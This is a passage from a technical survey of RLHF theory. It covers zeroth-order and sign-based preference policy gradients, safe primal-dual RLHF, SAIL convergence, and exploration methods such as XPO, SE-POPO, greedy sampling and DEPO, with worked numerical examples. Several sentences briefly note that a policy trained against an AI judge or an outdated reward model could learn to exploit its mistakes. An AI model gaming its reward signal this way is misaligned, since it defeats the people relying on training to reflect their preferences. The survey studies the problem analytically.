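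Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, do analyse gradient steps, but they assume that the true rewards are available. Their result therefore concerns generalisation from training prompts to new ones, and reward shift doesn't arise. They assume a reward that is linear in known, bounded features, r = θ*·φ, and a policy of the form π_ref · exp(θ·φ)/Z. With β = 1, the gradient is then

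V(θ) · (θ* − θ),

where V(θ) is the covariance of the features among the policy's responses, averaged over prompts. If probable responses have nearly the same features, V(θ) is small and so is the gradient, even when θ is far from θ*.

Their main further assumption is feature coverage, which means that the directions in which features vary on the training prompts must account for every feature vector, up to an error of order 1/n for n prompts. Under these assumptions, T steps of gradient ascent come within order T^(−1/4) + n^(−1/2) of the best objective value. If each step uses one randomly chosen prompt, the first term becomes T^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many steps. With 1,000 prompts, the first term in this bound falls to the size of the second after about a million steps with the full gradient, or 10¹² with single prompts.

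Both versions use the exact average over responses for each prompt, so they leave out the noise from sampling responses. The bound's constants grow as the smallest positive eigenvalue of V(θ) shrinks, so a flat objective can make the bound very large without changing its rate.

### Staying close can leave the reward flat

The obvious way to limit reward shift is to keep the policy near the old responses. When those responses come from the reference policy and the learned rewards lie between 0 and 1, the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem has a coverage factor of at most exp(1/β). With a mean squared error of 0.01, this guarantees a reward-shift bound below 1 only if β is above about 0.22. But at β = 0.22, a gap of 0.01 between the scores of two responses changes their relative probability by less than 5 per cent.

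The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a more general version of this conflict. If the prompts stay the same, a policy's gain in learned reward over the old policy is at most

√((coverage factor − 1) · reward variance),

with the variance taken over the old policy's responses. If that variance is 0.0001, gaining 0.3 requires a coverage factor of at least 901. With a mean squared error of 0.01, the bound on the misjudged reward is then about 3, ten times the gain. Whenever the variance is no larger than the mean squared error, these bounds can't guarantee any real improvement, whether the policy stays close or moves far away.

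A flat expected reward can be useful at the end of training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if the expected reward is flat around the final parameters, the policy is robust to small changes in its actions. Flatness around a poor initial policy doesn't help in this way, because the policy has to leave that region to improve.

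Fitting the reward model to comparisons of the current policy's responses can reduce both problems, and PG-RLHF does this in every phase. In the Pythia-2.8B experiment, replacing UltraFeedback comparisons with comparisons of the initial policy's responses doubled the reward variance and raised the reward model's accuracy on those responses from 58.7 to 66.0 per cent. But its accuracy on UltraFeedback responses fell from 76.2 to 63.0 per cent, so a reward model fitted only to the current policy's responses may become less accurate once that policy changes.

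## Estimating the policy gradient from comparisons without a reward model

A policy-gradient method doesn't need a reward model if it can use people's answers to determine how to change the policy's parameters. In *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, Zhang and Ying (2024) change the parameters slightly, ask people to compare the behaviour of the two versions, and estimate the gradient from the answers. "Zeroth-order" means that the method uses only a function's values, not its derivatives.

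DPO has no separate reward model either, but its derivation relies on the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem, and that solution extends to multi-step problems only if transitions are deterministic. The zeroth-order method also works with random transitions and with trajectories whose reward isn't a sum of per-step rewards.

### One update of ZPG

The main algorithm, ZPG, works on a policy with d parameters. Each update goes as follows:

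1. Draw a random direction v of length 1 and move the parameters a distance μ along it.
2. Sample N pairs of trajectories, with one from the current policy and one from the perturbed policy in each.
3. Ask M people about each pair, and convert the share p who prefer the perturbed policy's trajectory into a reward difference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this difference is log(p/(1 − p)).
4. Average the N differences to estimate how much better the perturbed policy is.
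5. Move the parameters by α · (d/μ) · (average difference) · v, where α is the learning rate.

Dividing by μ gives the slope in the direction v. The factor d is there because a random direction captures only 1/d of the gradient on average.

In the two-response example, A has reward 1, B has reward 0, and the policy gives A a probability of 0.2. Suppose v = (0.8, −0.6) and μ = 0.5. The perturbed policy then gives A a probability of 0.335, so its value is higher by 0.135. Of 100 pairs, about 27 have A from the perturbed policy and B from the current one, 13 have the reverse, and 60 have two identical responses. If enough people judge each pair, the estimated reward differences for these three groups are about 1, −1 and 0 per pair, and the average over all 100 pairs is about 0.14. The gradient estimate is (2/0.5) · 0.14 · (0.8, −0.6), or about (0.45, −0.34). With a learning rate of 0.5, the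 update raises A's probability to 0.27.

The true gradient is (0.16, −0.16). A single estimate can be far off because it always lies along v, but the errors mostly cancel over many directions.

ZPG needs many answers per pair because the conversion in step 3 is nonlinear. A single answer gives a share of 0 or 1, and the formula is infinite at both values. ZPG trims such shares, but the estimate is still biased when M is small.

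The perturbation can't be too small either, because the factor d/μ multiplies every error. With 100 pairs, sampling noise of about 0.06 in the average difference becomes an error of 0.25 in the gradient estimate, roughly the length of the true gradient. At μ = 0.05, the error would be about ten times as large.

### Small gradients and good policies

Zhang and Ying assume that the link function, the curve that turns reward differences into choice probabilities, is known and that its inverse is never steeper than some constant L. They also assume that the policy's value is a smooth function of its parameters. If total rewards lie between 0 and H, a policy picked at random from the T updates has an expected squared gradient of order

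Hd/T + d²√(log M/M) + Hd^(3/2)/√N.

The proof adds up the improvement from each update. A step along the gradient raises the value by roughly α times the gradient's squared length, minus the effects of bias and noise. Total improvement can't exceed H, so the gradient can't stay large for long. The new difficulty is the bias from human answers, whose effect is proportional to the gradient's length. The squared-length term outweighs this effect when the gradient is large, and the effect is small when the gradient is small.

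Reducing the squared gradient to ε takes about d⁸H³/ε⁵ answers in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of parameters, d, multiplies this by 256, and for a million parameters d⁸ alone is 10⁴⁸. The bound also omits its dependence on L, which is about 22,000 for the logistic curve when rewards can differ by 10.

Even this guarantee is only for a stationary policy, meaning one where the gradient is nearly zero, which need not be optimal. On the chain of 20 choices, the uniform policy almost never earns the reward, yet its gradient is already nearly zero before training begins.

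Zhang and Ying prove only local convergence, and they doubt that more is possible in such a general setting. Global convergence would follow from the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, under which the squared gradient is always at least a fixed positive multiple of the shortfall from the best value. The two-response example violates this condition. When A has probability p, the squared gradient is 2p²(1 − p)² and the shortfall is 1 − p, so the squared gradient divided by the shortfall is 2p²(1 − p), which falls to zero as p does.

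### Perturbing a block of parameters

The second algorithm, ZBCPG, changes only K randomly chosen parameters at a time, moving each up or down by μ/√K. It has the same convergence rate as ZPG. A developer could use it to perturb one layer of a network, or to have several machines test different blocks of parameters at once.

Zhang and Ying tested both algorithms with simulated judges on a 5 × 5 grid, where each move went in the opposite direction 40 per cent of the time. The final policies earned 1.94 with ZPG and 1.91 with ZBCPG, against 1.80 for PPO with a reward model, 1.71 for an online version of DPO and −4.13 for ordinary DPO. Each figure has a margin of 0.09, so the lead over PPO is small. PPO also had a KL penalty, which the new algorithms lacked, and its reward model was trained only on trajectories from the random initial policy.

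Each run used 1,000 updates, with 1,000 pairs per update and 1,000 answers per pair, for a total of a billion answers to train 100 parameters. With only 100 judges per pair, the final policies were about as good, but performance fluctuated more during training. When several blocks shared the same 1,000 judges, training was faster but ended with a worse policy.

### Using only the sign

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2026) removes the need to know the link function. The direction v now comes from a normal distribution, and the algorithm holds N votes between the current policy and the perturbed one. If the perturbed policy wins the majority, the parameters move along v, and otherwise they move the opposite way. If every vote were right, the average step would point along the gradient, and its length would not depend on the gradient's size. But where the objective is flat, the votes are close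 to random. In the two-response example, 100 single answers give a majority for the better policy only about 70 per cent of the time.

The link function must be smooth and increasing, with a positive slope at zero, and it must treat the two options symmetrically. These conditions don't ensure that the majority prefers the policy with the higher average reward.

Suppose one policy always earns 1, while another earns 2 with probability 0.2, 5 with probability 0.16, and nothing with probability 0.64. The second policy earns 0.2 more on average, but under the Bradley–Terry model it wins only 47.5 per cent of comparisons, so more votes would make the algorithm more certain of the wrong direction. ZPG gets this case right because, with enough answers per pair, it also measures the size of the rare win.

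The remedy is to have judges compare the average reward of two batches of D trajectories. The smallest difference in value that votes can reliably detect then shrinks at least as fast as H/√D, up to logarithms. With this bound, the expected length of the gradient is of order

√d · (√(H/T) + 1/N^(1/4) + √H/D^(1/4)),

if the link function's slope at zero is held fixed. The next table shows what each algorithm needs to bring the gradient's length down to g, leaving out constants and logarithms.

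| | ZPG | Sign-SZPO |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Hd/g² | Hd/g² |
| Answers | d⁸H³/g¹⁰ | d³H/g⁶ |
| Trajectories | d⁴H³/g⁶ | d⁵H³/g¹⁰ |
| Trajectories on each side of a question | 1 | d²H²/g⁴ |

Sign-SZPO needs far fewer answers, but nobody could give them because each question involves too many trajectories. With 100 parameters, a horizon of 10 and g = 0.1, an evaluator would have to compare two batches of 10 billion trajectories to answer each question.

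The experiments used single trajectories instead. In two simulated robot tasks, each algorithm made 1,000 updates, starting from a policy that imitated an expert. For each pair, 101 simulated judges gave preferences. The judges followed either the logistic curve or a linear one, while ZPG, PPO and DPO always assumed the logistic curve. The table gives average final returns over 50 runs.

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
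|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| PPO with reward model | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

Sign-SZPO's performance dropped little when the link function changed, and ZPG's dropped more. But a linear link function is the easiest case for majority votes, because the average vote then always favours the policy with the higher value. The tasks were also nearly deterministic, so the votes contained little noise. PPO's poor results are weak evidence against reward models in general, because PPO had very few trajectories per update.

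### Comparisons from every state

Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove global convergence for a harder problem, finding the most helpful policy whose harmlessness is at least b. People compare trajectories separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also judge whether single trajectories are harmless enough. The primal-dual algorithm maximises helpfulness plus λ times harmlessness, raising λ when harmlessness is below b and lowering it when harmlessness is above b.

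The first version uses NPG. To estimate the advantage of action a in state s, people compare a trajectory that starts with a in s with one in which the policy chooses its own first action there. The inverse link function turns their answers into a reward difference, whose average is the advantage. If some policy satisfies the harmlessness requirement with room to spare, the average shortfall in helpfulness over T updates is of order

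1/√T + L√(log M/M) + γ^H/(1 − γ).

The average violation of the harmlessness requirement has the same bound. The second term is the bias from using M answers per pair, and the third comes from cutting trajectories off after H steps.

This bound contains no coverage term because the algorithm assumes coverage. In every update, a simulator starts trajectories from every state with every action, so NPG gets advantages even for states that its policy never visits, as its fast convergence proof requires. On the chain of 20 choices, people would compare attempts at the last choice from the first update onwards. For a language model with token-level actions, every partial response is a state, so nobody could collect comparisons for all of them.

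The feedback term can also be large in the worst case. With a discount of 0.9, returns can differ by about 10, so L is again about 22,000 for the logistic curve. Bringing the term below 0.1 would take more than a trillion answers per pair, ignoring constants. In a simulation with 10 states and 4 actions, 64 answers per pair did about as well as 256, so this worst case is a poor guide to small problems.

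A second version replaces the state-by-state comparisons with ZPG's random perturbations. Liu and colleagues still obtain a global guarantee because they treat the action probabilities themselves as the parameters and start episodes from a distribution that covers every state. Agarwal and colleagues showed that no bad stationary policies exist under those conditions. The guarantee again assumes coverage, since its constants include the square of the mismatch between the states the best policy visits and the starting distribution.

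The optimisation error now shrinks only as d/T^(1/4). The theorem gives a feedback error of order √(log M/M) for helpfulness, but the supporting lemma yields only (log M/M)^(1/4). The algorithm as written can also produce perturbed probabilities that don't sum to one. With v and μ as before, (0.2, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0.5), which sums to 1.1.

### Global convergence from an added penalty

SAIL (Self-Improving Alignment) applies DPO's loss to responses that the current policy has just written and an annotator has compared. Its objective J measures how well the policy's probabilities, relative to the reference policy's, predict the annotator's choices. In *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that J may not be concave, so they subtract w · KL(π_ref ‖ π) from J. This term reverses the direction of the usual KL penalty, so it averages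 over the reference policy's responses instead of the current policy's.

Wu and colleagues use a policy whose scores are linear in known features and whose parameters must stay within a distance B of their initial values. The penalty's curvature then equals w times the Fisher information matrix, which here is the covariance of the features among the policy's responses. They assume that this covariance is at least some positive constant in every direction, for every permitted policy. A large enough w therefore outweighs any unfavourable curvature in J, so the penalised objective is strongly concave and satisfies the PL condition. The number of samples needed to come within ε of its maximum grows only slightly faster than 1/ε.

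The covariance condition rules out the hard cases. If the two-response policy has a single parameter for the difference between its scores, its Fisher information is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at p = 0.2 but only 0.001 at p = 0.001. The condition therefore excludes nearly deterministic policies unless its constant is tiny. With features of length at most 1, the limit on the parameters also prevents any response's probability from rising by more than a factor of exp(2B). At B = 1, a probability of one in a million can rise to at most about seven in a million.

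"Global" therefore means the best penalised score within this region, and that score isn't the true reward. J is highest when the policy often produces two different responses and correctly predicts which one people prefer. In the two-response example with β = 0.1, maximising J without the added penalty gives A a probability of about 0.70, while the exact solution of the usual KL-penalised problem gives it 0.9998. Adding the penalty with w = 0.1 lowers the 0.70 to about 0.31. Wu and colleagues bound how much the added penalty can lower J, but not how much it can lower the reward.

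The printed convergence rate also shrinks only if the objective's largest curvature is less than about 1.62 times its smallest. Standard results for projected gradient ascent on strongly concave functions have no such restriction, so it can probably be removed.

In the experiments closest to the theory, Wu and colleagues trained only the last layer of three language models and used GPT-4 to compare the models' responses with the dataset's preferred ones. At the best setting of w, the penalty raised SAIL's win rate from 1 to 4 per cent for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, from 16 to 23 per cent for the 3.8-billion model, and from 5 to 13 per cent for the 8-billion model.

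### The price of fresh comparisons

All of these methods use comparisons of the current policy's behaviour, so they can't keep rewarding a response that an outdated reward model overrates. But they need new answers for every update. ZPG used a million answers per update on the grid and then discarded them, whereas PG-RLHF reuses one fitted reward over many updates. Zhang and Ying suggest using momentum, which averages recent gradient estimates, to carry information over between updates.

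None of the methods explores deliberately. If A's probability is 0.001, the perturbation from the earlier example raises it to only 0.002. People then compare two different responses in about three of every 1,000 pairs and compare B with B in the rest.

ZPG depends heavily on the number of parameters because it uses perturbations, which aren't needed to avoid a reward model. If both trajectories in a pair come from the current policy, REINFORCE can replace the first trajectory's reward with the estimated reward difference, so the second trajectory acts as a baseline. In the two-response example, A against B gives an update of (0.8, −0.8) and B against A gives (0.2, −0.2), each with probability 0.16. The average is exactly the true gradient, with no factor of d/μ. This method still needs many answers per pair and a known link function. Perturbations make more sense when the link is unknown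 or when computing derivatives takes too much memory.

Zhang and Ying also suggest replacing people with an AI judge. This might make a billion answers affordable, but the judge would then serve as a reward model, and the policy could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

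## Exploration bonuses for language models: XPO and its successors

The exploration methods in earlier sections rely on visit counts, policy covers or confidence widths, all of which are hard to maintain for a large language model. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) adds a single term to the DPO loss to encourage exploration. The resulting algorithm, XPO, has a guarantee that holds even if the initial model rarely produces good responses.

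### The term that XPO adds

DPO doesn't need a separate reward model because the policy can store the reward itself. Taking logarithms in the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem gives

β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y) − V*(x),

where V*(x) = β log Z(x) is the highest penalised value that any policy can reach on prompt x. The left side is the reward minus a constant for each prompt, and that constant cancels when people compare two responses. DPO treats the left side as the reward implied by whatever policy it is training. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the DPO loss is

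−log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)) ).

In online DPO, the current policy writes both responses in each new pair. In XPO, the current policy writes one and the reference policy writes the other, ỹ. After each comparison, XPO chooses the policy that minimises the total DPO loss on all pairs so far, plus

α · Σ log π(ỹᵢ|xᵢ),

where α sets the strength of exploration. This term favours policies that give a low probability to the responses the reference policy wrote.

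Rearranging the identity as V*(x) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) shows why this is optimistic. With the reward held fixed, a policy that makes a given response less probable implies a higher value. In the two-response example at β = 0.5, the exact solution lowers B's probability from 0.8 to 0.35. B's reward is 0, so the implied value is 0.41, the true optimum. A policy that gave B a probability of only 0.1 would imply a value of 1.04, and a reward gap between A and B of 1.79 instead of 1. Once people have compared A with B often enough, the DPO loss rules this policy out. Before then, XPO may well choose this policy, which will produce A most of the time.

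Like DPO, XPO extends to multi-step problems only if transitions are deterministic.

### Learning from a weak initial model

Online DPO explores only through the randomness of its own policy, so if A starts at probability 0.001, it nearly always compares B with B. Xie and colleagues prove that for any β below about 0.087, there is a two-response problem in which, with constant probability, every policy from the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds has a penalised value at least 1/8 below the best. At β = 0.01, this lasts about 134,000 rounds. In the same situation, XPO's added term pushes B's probability down as far as the policy class allows, so the next response is almost certainly A.

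The proof of XPO's guarantee starts from an exact formula for a policy's shortfall in penalised value:

E[β log π(ỹ) − β log π*(ỹ)] + E[e(y) − e(ỹ)].

Here π* is the best policy under the penalised objective, y comes from π, ỹ comes from the reference policy, and e(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y) is the error in the implied reward. The added term keeps the first part small, and the DPO loss controls the second. Both parts are zero for π*, so the policy that minimises XPO's objective can't do much worse than π* on the data collected so far. But those data come from earlier policies, and the formula requires small errors on responses from the new policy.

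Coverability connects the two. It is defined as

C_cov = the smallest value, over all distributions μ, of the largest ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x),

where the largest ratio is over all prompts, responses and policies in the class. If C_cov is small, a single distribution covers every policy the algorithm might choose, so new policies can't keep producing responses unlike those in the data. The algorithm doesn't need to know μ or sample from it. Earlier guarantees used the same ratio with the reference policy as μ, which can make it enormous.

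The theorem also assumes that the policy class contains π* and that |log(π/π_ref)| never exceeds V_max/β, for some constant V_max. After T rounds, the best policy found is then within

(V_max + R_max) · exp(2R_max) · √(C_cov · log|Π| / T)

of the optimum, up to logarithms and constants. R_max is the range of the rewards and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The number of comparisons therefore grows as C_cov/ε², with no factor of exp(1/β).

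The chain of 20 choices shows how much coverability can help. With a uniform reference policy, DR-PO's coverage ratio was about a trillion. But any mistake ends the episode, so only 61 trajectories are possible, and C_cov is at most 61.

If a language model instead made all 20 choices before anyone judged them, there would be about a trillion possible responses, and C_cov would equal that number for an unrestricted policy class. XPO's guarantee is therefore useful for language models only if the policy class has enough structure to keep C_cov small. Xie and colleagues also prove a version of the guarantee that uses a more general measure of complexity, which stays moderate when the problem is linear in a few features.

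### Improving the comparison response

Like PG-RLHF's bound, XPO's still contains the exponential constant from the logistic curve, which Xie and colleagues consider intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. The number of comparisons depends on the square of this constant, so a reward range of 5 contributes a factor of about 500 million.

Chen and colleagues' 2025 paper on reward scale traces the problem to the response used for comparison. Suppose the best response has a reward of 10, the current policy's response has 8, and the reference policy's has 0. The best response then beats the reference response 99.995 per cent of the time, and the current policy's response beats it 99.966 per cent of the time, a difference that takes thousands of comparisons to detect. Against a response with a reward of 7.5, the same two responses would win 92 and 62 per cent of the time.

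SE-POPO divides training into about R_max intervals. In each interval, a fixed policy called the sampler writes the second response of every pair. The policy learned in that interval then becomes the next sampler, and training starts again from the reference policy. SE-POPO also changes the bonus to reward a high estimated probability of beating the sampler instead of a high implied value.

The proof uses a lemma that converts win rates into rewards. If a response's reward is at most 1 higher than that of the sampler's response, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R_max times its shortfall in win rate. Each interval brings the policy close to the best possible win rate against the sampler. If the policy's responses are still at most 1 better than the sampler's, the lemma implies that their rewards are also close to the best possible. Otherwise, the policy has improved on the sampler by more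 than 1, which can happen only about R_max times.

The resulting bound is about d·R_max⁷·log|R|/ε² comparisons, where d is the number of features and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. When the reward range R_max is 10, R_max⁷ is 10 million, while the exponential factor in XPO's bound is about 2 × 10¹⁷.

The main theorem assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features. The Bradley–Terry curve isn't linear, so expressing it this way may require a very large number of features. Chen and colleagues extend the result to a more general complexity measure. The theorem also requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T and the best policy to have bounded KL divergence from the reference policy. The second condition is mild, since a best response with an initial probability of one in a million gives a divergence of only about 14.

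In experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the practical gains were small. After three rounds of training, the win rates on held-out prompts were 72.4 per cent for iterative DPO, 73.0 for XPO and 73.3 for SE-POPO, with the same reward model judging responses in both training and testing. On the public benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a different judge and adjusts for length, the scores were 36.1, 38.2 and 40.1. Both exploratory methods produced responses about 4 per cent longer than DPO's. Chen and colleagues expected this, because their simplified bonus and XPO's both favour longer responses.

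A separate test used DPO without a bonus and varied only which policy generated the second response. After three rounds, the win rate against the initial model was 91.2 per cent when the current policy generated both responses and 89.4 per cent when the reference policy generated the second. This result fits the theory, although XPO's proof relies on a fixed policy for the second response.

### Where optimistic sampling fails

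*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that an optimistic algorithm can fail because of how it chooses pairs of responses. Its first example concerns VPO, a 2024 algorithm with a bonus similar to XPO's. VPO draws both responses from the current policy but measures its bonus relative to a fixed calibration policy.

The example has three responses, with rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the calibration policy favours the best one. There is a 4/9 chance that the first pair doesn't include the best response. When that happens, VPO gives the best response the lowest reward allowed, because this makes the other two look as good as possible compared with the calibration policy. The best response's probability falls below exp(−r_max/β), where r_max is the highest reward the algorithm allows. From then on, VPO almost always compares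 the two bad responses with each other, which doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the best one.

With probability at least 0.16, the penalised value stays at least 1/2 below the optimum for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds. For r_max = 1, that is about 11,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and 240 million at β = 0.05.

XPO avoids this problem by drawing the second response from the reference policy, but Li and Yan's second example shows that this can fail too. The reference policy nearly always writes a response with reward 0. Two rare responses, each with probability 1/κ, have rewards of r_max and r_max − 2. If r_max is 10, both beat the common response more than 99.9 per cent of the time. As long as they win every comparison, the data don't show which of the two is better, and the learned policy gives them equal probability.

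With probability at least 1/64, the shortfall is at least 0.01 in every round after the first, up to round κ or exp(r_max)/2, whichever is smaller. For r_max = 10 and a large κ, this limit is about 11,000 rounds. The 0.01 bound is cautious, and at β = 0.1 the actual shortfall in this example is about 0.93. Some exponential dependence on the reward range therefore comes from XPO's sampling itself, although XPO's upper bound has a larger exponent.

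Li and Yan's own algorithm compares a response from the latest policy with one from the policy before it. It also measures the bonus relative to the latest policy, so the comparison improves every round instead of once per interval as in SE-POPO. Its regret grows as

κ^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

times a polynomial in the number of responses, r_max and log T. Here κ more generally measures how strongly the reference policy disagrees with human preferences. At β = 0.1, even a κ of a million contributes a factor of only about 4, and the exponent of T is 0.52, close to the usual square root. At β = 1, the exponent is 0.67. Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential factors makes a slower rate unavoidable.

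The theorem covers only bandits with no prompts and no shared features. It supports the sampling rule, but its bound grows at least quadratically with the number of responses, so it gives no useful estimate for a language model.

### Greedy sampling without a bonus

A strong enough KL penalty can make an exploration bonus unnecessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses an algorithm that fits a reward function to all comparisons so far, then takes the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem for that reward as its new policy. The new policy generates one response in the next pair, and the reference policy generates the other. "Greedy" means that the algorithm uses its reward estimate without adding a bonus, even though the policy still samples responses at random.

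Greedy algorithms usually fail because they stop trying an action that looked bad early on. The KL penalty prevents this. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every possible solution satisfies

exp(−1/β) ≤ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ exp(1/β).

When β = 0.5, a response with a reference probability of 0.2 always keeps a probability of at least 0.027, however wrong the algorithm's estimate of its quality is, so new comparisons will eventually correct the error.

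The penalty also reduces the loss from small reward errors. The penalised objective is flat near the best policy, so the loss in value is at most 1/β times the mean squared reward error. In the two-response example at β = 0.5, estimating A's reward as 0.9 instead of 1 lowers the penalised value by 0.0024, and halving the error reduces that loss to about 0.0006. Squared errors shrink roughly as 1/t after t comparisons, so regret over T rounds grows roughly as the sum of 1/t, which is about log T. Without the penalty, the loss can be proportional to the error itself, which shrinks only as 1/√t, and regret then grows as √T.

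The regret is of order

exp(1/β) · d · log(N·T),

where d is the eluder dimension and N is the number of candidate reward functions. The exponential factor comes from the bounded ratio, which the proof uses to convert errors under the reference policy into errors under other policies. It is about 7 at β = 0.5, 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.02. Li and Yan cite 0.01 and 0.02 as the best values reported for InstructGPT, though the effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards.

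This result is consistent with the failure of online DPO, because a logarithmic regret bound is of little use until T is much larger than exp(1/β). Wu and colleagues leave open whether this factor is necessary, but Xie and colleagues' example suggests that methods without deliberate exploration can't entirely avoid an exponential factor. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, greedy sampling had only slightly more regret than optimistic algorithms, but they used β = 1, which makes the exponential factor less than 3.

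The same approach works when no reward function can represent the preferences. The algorithm then estimates the preference probabilities directly and plays the equilibrium of a KL-penalised game. Its regret again grows logarithmically, whereas earlier results for this setting implied growth of order √T.

### What a bonus still buys

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, give the clearest case for keeping a bonus. They study a family of penalties that includes the KL divergence and prove that an optimistic algorithm has regret of order

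(1/β) · C_f · d · log(N·T),

where C_f depends on the penalty and equals 1 for KL. At β = 0.1, the bonus therefore replaces a factor of 22,000 with a factor of 10. But computing it requires the same kind of search over reward functions that makes confidence sets impractical for neural networks.

The constant C_f measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to changes in the estimated reward. Adding a chi-squared term to the KL penalty reduces this sensitivity to 1/(1 + 2w) of its value under KL alone, where w = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Reward errors on responses the policy already favours then change it less. However, C_f is the maximum sensitivity over all responses, so it stays close to 1 if any response's probability has fallen far below its reference level. Regret is also defined by a different objective for each penalty, so a smaller regret bound doesn't imply a higher true reward.

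A second algorithm in the same paper avoids the search. It mainly samples responses according to how much their probabilities would change if the reward estimate changed. Under a KL penalty, this rule amounts to sampling from the current policy, which helps explain why greedy sampling works. The shortfall shrinks as 1/T, but only asymptotically, so the theorem doesn't give the number of rounds before this rate applies.

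The next table compares the bounds under a KL penalty, leaving out logarithms and polynomial factors in quantities other than ε. ε refers to the true reward for SE-POPO and to the penalised objective for the other methods.

| Algorithm | Who writes the second response | Comparisons needed | Exponential factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Reference policy | 1/ε² | exp(4R_max) |
| SE-POPO | Policy from the previous interval | 1/ε² | None |
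| Li and Yan | Previous policy | 1/ε^(2+β) | None |
| Greedy sampling | Reference policy | 1/ε | exp(1/β), for rewards in [0, 1] |
| Optimistic algorithm, 2026 | Previous policy | 1/ε | None, for rewards in [0, 1] |

Regret can even stay bounded forever under the easier measure used in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026). This measure ignores the policy's randomness and scores only the response that the fitted reward ranks highest. If every candidate reward function separates its best response from all others by a fixed margin, a wrong response can rank highest only when the fitted reward is noticeably wrong. The probability of such a poor fit falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so the total expected loss is finite.

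The constant in that total can be huge. For pairwise comparisons, it grows as exp(8B/β), where B is the largest absolute reward after centring. With B = 0.5 and β = 0.1, that is about 2 × 10¹⁷. A fixed margin is also unlikely for language models, which can phrase nearly the same answer in many ways. Kang's result does show that an algorithm can identify the best response before it has learned the right probability for every response, but a developer would still have to find that response among all the possible ones.

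Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take a more practical approach. They argue that bonuses like XPO's don't track how well past comparisons cover each kind of response, so a policy may stop producing a response after very little feedback on it. Their algorithm, DEPO, takes features of each response from a frozen language model and represents a pair of responses by ψ, the difference between their features. It then computes Jin and colleagues' confidence width from ψ and adds a multiple of it to the estimated reward gap. DEPO projects the features to a fixed, smaller dimension, which makes the width feasible to compute.

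DEPO's theory is weaker than its motivation. The confidence width grows exponentially with the reward scale. The regret analysis also assumes a diversity condition: for every pair of policies the algorithm might reach, the ψ of each new response pair must vary, on average, by at least some γ > 0 in every direction. Under that condition, the data would eventually cover every direction even without a bonus. The condition fails if the policy and the sampler both settle on the same response, since ψ is then zero.

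The implementation also differs from the ideal bonus. To avoid drawing new responses during each update, it applies the bonus to past responses, inside a logistic function. When the scaled confidence width is 1, the bonus nearly doubles the push towards a response whose implied reward has fallen to −2, but reduces the push towards a response at its reference probability by about a fifth. So in practice, DEPO may do more to preserve uncertain responses that the policy has already moved away from than to find new ones. Zhang and colleagues report better results than strong baselines across benchmarks, but the f-divergence bound gives a stronger theoretical reason to use a bonus.

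### Finding responses is a separate cost

All these bounds are on the number of comparisons, but a language model also has to find responses worth comparing. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) count reward queries separately from samples drawn from the model. They study policies of the form π_ref · exp(θ·φ/β)/Z, where the features φ are known, and algorithms that can access the model only by sampling from it.

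They prove that an algorithm can need few reward queries even when the base model covers good responses poorly. But in the worst case, the number of responses it must draw grows at least in proportion to the coverage coefficient, which measures how much more probable good responses are under the target policy than under the base model. Suppose the reward depends on ten features. A modest number of reward queries on varied responses can determine it accurately, but if only one response in a million has the right combination of features, the algorithm may still need about a million draws to find it. XPO can therefore reduce the number of human answers that a weak initial model requires, but within this framework no exploration bonus can remove the need to search for good responses.

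The SpannerSampling algorithm comes close to the lower bound. It draws many responses from the base model and selects a small set whose features roughly span those of the rest. It queries rewards only for that set, which is enough to estimate the linear reward on the other responses. To answer a prompt, it draws from the base model again and keeps or rejects each response based on the estimated rewards. It requires linear rewards with known features, a base model with adequate coverage, and extra computation each time it produces a response.

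Foster and colleagues also prove that algorithms that output an ordinary policy from the class, without this extra computation at inference time, can't achieve a similar guarantee in polynomial time. Under stronger assumptions about the features, exploring token by token can replace coverage of whole responses with coverage of single tokens. For the 53-token response in the DR-PO section, this would replace a ratio of about 9 × 10¹⁵ for the whole response with a ratio of 2 for each token.

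### The exact-optimiser assumption

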